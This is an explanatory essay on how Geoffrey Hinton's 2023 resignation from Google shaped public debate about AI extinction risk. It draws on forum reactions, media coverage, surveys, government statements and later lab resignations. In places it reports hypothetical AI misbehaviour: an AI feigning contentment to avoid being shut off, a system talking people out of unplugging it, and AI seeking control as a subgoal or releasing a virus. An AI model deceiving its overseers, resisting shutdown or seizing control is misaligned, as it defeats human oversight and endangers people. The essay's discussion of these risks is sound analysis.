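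Hinton also answered some audience questions firmly. When someone asked about open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, he asked how they felt about "open source development of nuclear weapons". On whether AI systems might manipulate people by asking for rights, he said that if he were an AI he would pretend not to want any, because asking would frighten people into turning him off. He also said that if superintelligence was five years away, the problem could not be left to philosophers and needed people with practical experience. This was awkward for LessWrong, since much of the early thinking about alignment there came from people who did not build AI systems.

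Mowshowitz was most interested in Hinton's advice that developers put as much effort into keeping AI under control as into making it better. He expected many people to call this completely unreasonable. In its defence, he argued that people require similar effort, since every organisation spends a large part of its time and money keeping its members working toward the same ends, and much of raising a child is the same kind of work. He added that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 for months of safety checks and had given up some of the model's usefulness to make it behave acceptably, and that the company could not have sold it otherwise.

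The comparison makes equal effort sound less extravagant, but it doesn't show that the effort would be enough. Managers and parents deal with people whose abilities are roughly like their own, or will be one day. The checks on GPT-4 were meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers, and they offer little guidance on controlling a system that can outwit the people checking it. Hinton thought that rules written by a less intelligent party would fail for this reason.

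### Why the Alignment Forum was a less natural place for the news

The posts and comments described so far were on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Members of the Alignment Forum had little reason to post or promote a link to a newspaper article there, because it would contain no technical research.

Hinton had also given alignment researchers little to work on. They had known his argument about subgoals for years, and his argument about sharing gave them a reason to expect the problem sooner but no way to solve it. His departure mattered mainly because it might change what the public and other scientists believed, which was a subject for LessWrong.

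### The radiology prediction

Hinton had offered no calculation for his forecast of 5 to 20 years, so his record as a forecaster was worth checking. A commenter under Shai's linkpost asked whether anyone knew of other predictions he had made about AI, and could offer only one. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, although it might take ten. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) gives the full remark, in which he compared a radiologist to the coyote that has run over the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down. The commenter restated this as a testable prediction that by November 2026, deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, except where the law requires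 a trained physician.

Others thought Hinton had already been proved wrong about radiologists. One commenter objected that radiology is mostly surgery guided by images, which is much harder to automate, but only some radiologists mostly do that work. In a better reply, another commenter wrote that deep learning already did better than the average radiologist on many tasks, but that hospitals still needed to train radiologists. The commenter added that when deep learning shortened part of ophthalmologists' work, they used the time to do more. The commenter also cited An Tang, a Montreal radiologist who had led a Canadian radiology task force on AI. Tang expected a doctor and an algorithm together to do better than either alone, because they make different kinds of mistakes.

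Mowshowitz took up a similar dispute in June. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had shared a thread about Hinton's "infamous prediction", which argued that thinkers far from the practical details tend to find applications trivial, when most of the value lies in those details. Mowshowitz thought that most of the value lies in knowing which patients have which problems, and that if AI became more accurate than radiologists, people would die wherever hospitals did not use it. He accepted that the practical obstacles were real but expected them to give way sooner than the sceptics expected.

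The deadline has now passed, and Hinton was close to right about reading images. In September 2026 *Science* published DAMO RADAR, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and several hospitals and research institutions that looks for 146 conditions in 18 organs on abdominal CT scans. The Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) reports in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) that the model had an average AUC of 0.913 on nearly 40,000 real examinations. If one patient has a condition and another does not, the model gives the first a higher score about 91 times in 100. The researchers also compared it with 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients. On average, it did better than all 15 junior radiologists and 8 of the 11 senior ones, and the other three were only slightly ahead. But these scans covered one part of the body, and in ordinary practice a radiologist also has the patient's history and laboratory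 results.

Hinton was wrong about the profession. According to an economist Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, and a large shortage remains. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology posts in May 2026, and the average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, confirmed in the month of the deadline that radiologists were still in demand. However, his figure of 600 missing workers in the San Francisco Bay Area refers to the technologists who operate the scanners, so it is not evidence of whether AI can read the results.

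The commenter's test made an exception for legal requirements, so employment figures alone do not decide it. The American public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, which would keep radiologists in work even if AI read every scan better. The test fails because radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and in some cases carry out procedures, and no image-reading model does these things. Faster reading also leaves them more time for other work. 澎湃新闻 reports that radiologists using DAMO RADAR spent 30.7 per cent less time on each case and detected about 10 per cent more of the disease present.

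*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) argues that people can safely hand a task to a machine only if they understand the task well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. This is another reason to keep training radiologists. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, they would now have a worse shortage and fewer people able to notice such errors. In 2025 Hinton said he had been talking only about image analysis. That is a reasonable account of his forecast, but his advice was to stop training people for the whole job.

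The mistake is relevant to his warning about extinction, though it does not refute it. Hinton judged fairly well what the technology would be able to do, but wrongly assumed that the consequences would follow quickly. His claim that AI will become smarter than people is mostly a judgement about the technology, while his claim that it may then take control also depends on what developers, governments and the systems themselves do. His experience in building neural networks is less useful for predicting their actions. His errors have not all been toward alarm. He expected too much too soon in radiology, but a year earlier he had given Bostrom a date for true AI that was decades later than the one he gave in 2023.

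## Whether the departure made extinction risk from AI more credible in public

An idea gains credibility when journalists report it seriously, scientists publicly endorse it, governments respond to it and the public comes to believe it. During 2023, the idea that AI could cause human extinction reached magazine covers and government speeches, where it had rarely appeared before. Hinton's contribution to this change is harder to determine because much else was happening in AI that spring when he left Google.

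### The order of events

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the pause letter appeared eight days later. Hinton's departure became public on 1 May. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and on 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at a Senate hearing. Bengio published an essay on rogue AI on 22 May. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, released its statement on extinction risk, which Hinton signed.

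GPT-4, rather than Hinton's departure, may have caused most of these events. It helped change Hinton's mind and could have alarmed other people directly. The pause letter had already brought the subject to the newspapers. The White House meeting came only three days after the news about Hinton, so officials had probably begun arranging it earlier.

A few effects can be traced to Hinton. Catherine Olsson, who worked at Anthropic, responded to his comments by writing that she often thought about when she would quit, and that "this move will influence me" (quoted in Olson, *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner*). Hinton also said that the White House had asked for his advice since he left Google (Royle, 2023, *'Godfather of A.I.' says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*).

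### Press coverage

The science journalist Stuart Ritchie noted that much of the coverage of Hinton's departure mentioned his worries about misinformation and jobs but not extinction. Metz's article discussed these nearer harms first, so reporters who summarised it quickly could easily have stopped there.

Some reporters played down Hinton's warning about AI taking control even when they had his own words. In a report for NPR at the end of May, Allyn (2023) played a clip of Hinton warning that machines smarter than people might "get bad motives and take control." Allyn then told listeners that Hinton meant something more like disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections. In the next clip, Hinton said that this wasn't just a science fiction problem.

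Platformer's *Why I'm having trouble covering AI* is a better example of influence. A week after the departure, the newsletter weighed Hinton's warning against the optimism of Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI pioneer, and added a statement to its About page that AI poses "serious and potentially existential risks to life as we know it." But its writer had also been talking to AI safety researchers, and he summarized Hinton's concerns as misinformation, lost jobs and killer robots.

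Extinction became harder to leave out of news coverage after the CAIS statement, a single sentence solely about that risk. In June, TIME ran a cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites it as one of many doomsday stories. A writer at CJR, a magazine about journalism, suggested that reporters might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question, even though experts disagreed about the threat.

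In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues found that Swedish newspaper opinion articles about AI put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. They searched opinion pages from January 2000 to October 2023 and judged that 74 of the 318 articles that mentioned AI were really about it. Three researchers then sorted these 74 by whether the main argument concerned no risk, a concrete short-term risk, or a long-term risk that was hypothetical or existential. The sample is small, covers one country, contains no news reports and cannot separate Hinton's influence from ChatGPT's, but it is evidence against the idea that extinction took over the whole debate.

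The subject was still new to many people three years later. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. If so, those people had either missed the 2023 coverage or forgotten it.

### Other scientists

The CAIS statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 researchers and executives had signed it when it was first reported. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* names the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, along with researchers who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. AltaML, a Canadian AI company, did not sign. One of its co-founders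 told BetaKit for *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn "risk of extinction from AI"* that the company accepted the statement in principle but found its wording "overly alarmist".

Executives at Google signed without resigning, so Hinton could probably have done so too, but leaving made his signature harder to dismiss. Critics said that companies talked about extinction to make their products sound powerful and to draw attention away from present harms. That charge fits a serving executive better than someone who has just given up his job. Hinton still had his investment in Cohere, but its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, did not want such warnings. He said in an Associated Press article carried by Fortune that talk of models launching an extinction-level event was harmful to practical work on policy.

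On 3 May, Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though more optimistic. He said his main concern about current chatbots was people using them for disinformation, cyberattacks and attacks on democracy. His essay of 22 May, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, was mostly about much more capable systems. It defined a rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity.

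Bengio's essay started from the hypotheses that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because the brain is itself a biological machine, and that a computer that could learn as well as a person would surpass people, because computers have other technical advantages. If so, someone could build a superintelligent system that pursued its own goals, which might be dangerous unless those goals reliably included human well-being. Someone might build a rogue AI on purpose to destroy humanity, Bengio wrote, or a system might adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing an innocent one. His example was an AI told to fix climate change that designed a virus to reduce the human population. He also answered objections and conceded that harm was possible but not certain.

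Bengio had signed the pause letter in March, and the essay thanks David Krueger, an alignment researcher who, as a doctoral student years earlier, had discussed the subject with him. The two laureates were also responding to the same new models, so Bengio's change of emphasis in three weeks may not have been due to Hinton's influence.

A large minority of AI experts was already worried before Hinton left. In a survey that Stanford published in April 2023, 36 per cent of them said that AI could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe", according to Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*. Later in 2023, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about what would follow if AI came to outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports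 that 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

AI Impacts, which ran this survey, had found a higher figure in 2022, when 48 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The second survey drew on more conferences, so the fall may not be a real change of opinion. But worry among researchers did not surge after Hinton's warning. The main change was that prominent scientists said in public what many of their colleagues had already told pollsters.

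Experts have continued to disagree. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, revived the argument in 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objected that such claims were speculative and diverted attention from lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

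### Governments

American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed AI's risks without including the collapse of society, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. In late March 2023, people in the room laughed when a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, but nobody laughed when a reporter asked about extinction again after the CAIS statement.

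The Senate hearing on 16 May fell between these two moments. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led the hearing, read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Even two weeks after Hinton's warning, he suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare.

By September, political leaders had begun to repeat the CAIS statement. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used its words in a speech, and Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, did the same at the United Nations. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, 2025) quotes Dowden and also António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who spoke of an "existential threat" at Davos in January 2024. Hundreds of people had signed the CAIS statement, so any influence Hinton had on von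 der Leyen and Dowden came mostly through it, not through his resignation.

This attention did not last everywhere. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué on AI safety that critics had called weak, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). In September 2026, American politicians were discussing extinction risk again. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called it "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence.

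### Public opinion

Many Americans were worried about AI before Hinton announced his departure. At the start of April 2023, YouGov polled more than 20,000 adults, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race. Reuters and Ipsos polled about 4,400 adults between 9 and 15 May and found that 61 per cent thought AI could threaten civilisation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when YouGov gave 1,001 voters the exact wording of the CAIS statement in July, 70 per cent agreed with it.

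The 46 and 70 per cent figures do not show a rise, because the first question was about personal worry and the last was about whether the world should reduce a risk, which people can support while thinking the risk is small. Answers also depend on who is asked. When a student association put the CAIS wording to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40 per cent agreed. The polls show that the public was open to the idea of extinction risk from AI in 2023, but they do not show that Hinton changed anyone's mind.

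By 2026 Americans had turned against parts of the AI industry, but largely for reasons other than extinction risk. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 per cent said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity rates. People can oppose data centres over electricity rates without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

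### The dispute over Timnit Gebru

Some of the strongest objections to Hinton came from people who had criticised Google while they worked there. Margaret Mitchell led its AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, and Google forced Mitchell out after Gebru's departure. Mitchell told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power, especially when Google removed Gebru. Gebru had studied the harms of large language models before companies sold them widely.

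On 2 May, CNN's Jake Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Gebru more. According to the transcript from CNN (2023), Hinton replied that their concerns were "rather different" from his and that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. He ended by saying that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as an AI takeover, a remark Sotala later quoted on LessWrong.

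The remark is a little less dismissive in context, because Hinton was explaining why he did not put himself and Gebru in the same group. But he didn't answer the question, because someone can think a colleague's research is less important than his own and still defend her when she loses her job over it.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who had organised protests at Google against military work, called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* that it was stunning to claim that the present harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were not existential. Hinton used the word to mean a threat to the existence of humanity, while Whittaker used it to mean a threat to the lives of particular people. Whittaker also said that there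 was no evidence of consciousness in large models and that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument does not require consciousness, and he expected a smarter system to talk people out of unplugging it.

The quarrel made his warning less persuasive to people who might have been allies. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes one camp concerned with AI's present social harms and another concerned with losing control of future systems. It says the first camp's grievances include having its concerns called less "existentially serious." It argues that the camps' main real disagreement is over how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that both distrust the companies' sense of responsibility. Hinton had just praised Google's sense of responsibility, which put him at odds with both camps.

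### Authority and argument

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* that people worried about AGI relied on one-sentence statements, signatures and arguments from authority. Hinton's name carried a lot of weight, so Cowen thought it worth looking at what Hinton actually believed.

He took his evidence from an interview in the New Statesman. In it, Hinton repeated that ChatGPT understands what it says, and added that people have no "inner theatre" in which they experience their thoughts. Cowen thought this was wrong and also irrelevant, because, he wrote, it is easy to imagine very dangerous AI even if people have an inner life that machines lack.

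Cowen was right that the danger does not depend on whether machines have an inner life. But the interviewer had asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his own position, and Hinton was explaining where he and LeCun disagreed. Cowen shows that Hinton held a doubtful view about the mind, which is a good reason not to defer to him on everything. However, Cowen's post does not discuss Hinton's main reason for expecting a loss of control, which was that control is a useful subgoal.

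A reply from jai, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more limited appeal to authority than Cowen feared. It quotes LeCun's statement that the people terrified of AGI are rarely those who build AI models, and counters that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories are worried. According to jai, people could still raise other objections, but they could no longer say that the risk was a fringe idea that real experts did not take seriously.

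This is a sound use of authority, because a founder's concern refutes the claim that no founder is concerned, even though it cannot show that the danger is real. The Stanford survey had already refuted the broader claim about experts with a much larger group. But few people outside the field read such surveys, while anyone could understand that one of the technology's inventors was frightened of it.

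### Later resignations

Several other people have since left AI laboratories with public warnings. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post that received 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 received about 1 million in two days. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that Axios reported had over 110 million views.

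Coxon was much less eminent than Hinton, so fame in the field cannot explain why his warning spread so widely. Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. In May 2023 most people were still astonished by ChatGPT and Hinton had no public backlash to draw on, but by September 2026 a majority of Americans opposed new data centres. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so neither Coxon's huge audience nor Hinton's slower effect is evidence of whether their warnings were correct. AI had also become much more capable by 2026, which gave people a better reason to listen.

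In October 2026 Bengio went further and publicly urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, though in 2023 he had thought that Hinton could have stayed at Google and spoken out. Demis Hassabis, who signed the CAIS statement while head of Google DeepMind, reportedly also thought that Hinton could have stayed and spoken out. But that statement criticised no company, and a chief executive has more freedom to speak than most of his staff. In a 2025 podcast quoted in Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, Hinton called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google "a myth", but said that nobody can take a company's money without being influenced by its interests.

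The reaction to Coxon supports part of each view. His resignation drew attention to his warning, but according to Axios the warning became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed it. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. He could speak with authority about the company's plans because he still worked there. Yet many people dismissed his post as a blunder or as marketing for Anthropic's upcoming public share sale. Coxon was harder to suspect of marketing because, as Fortune (2026) reports, he had given up his Anthropic shares when he resigned.
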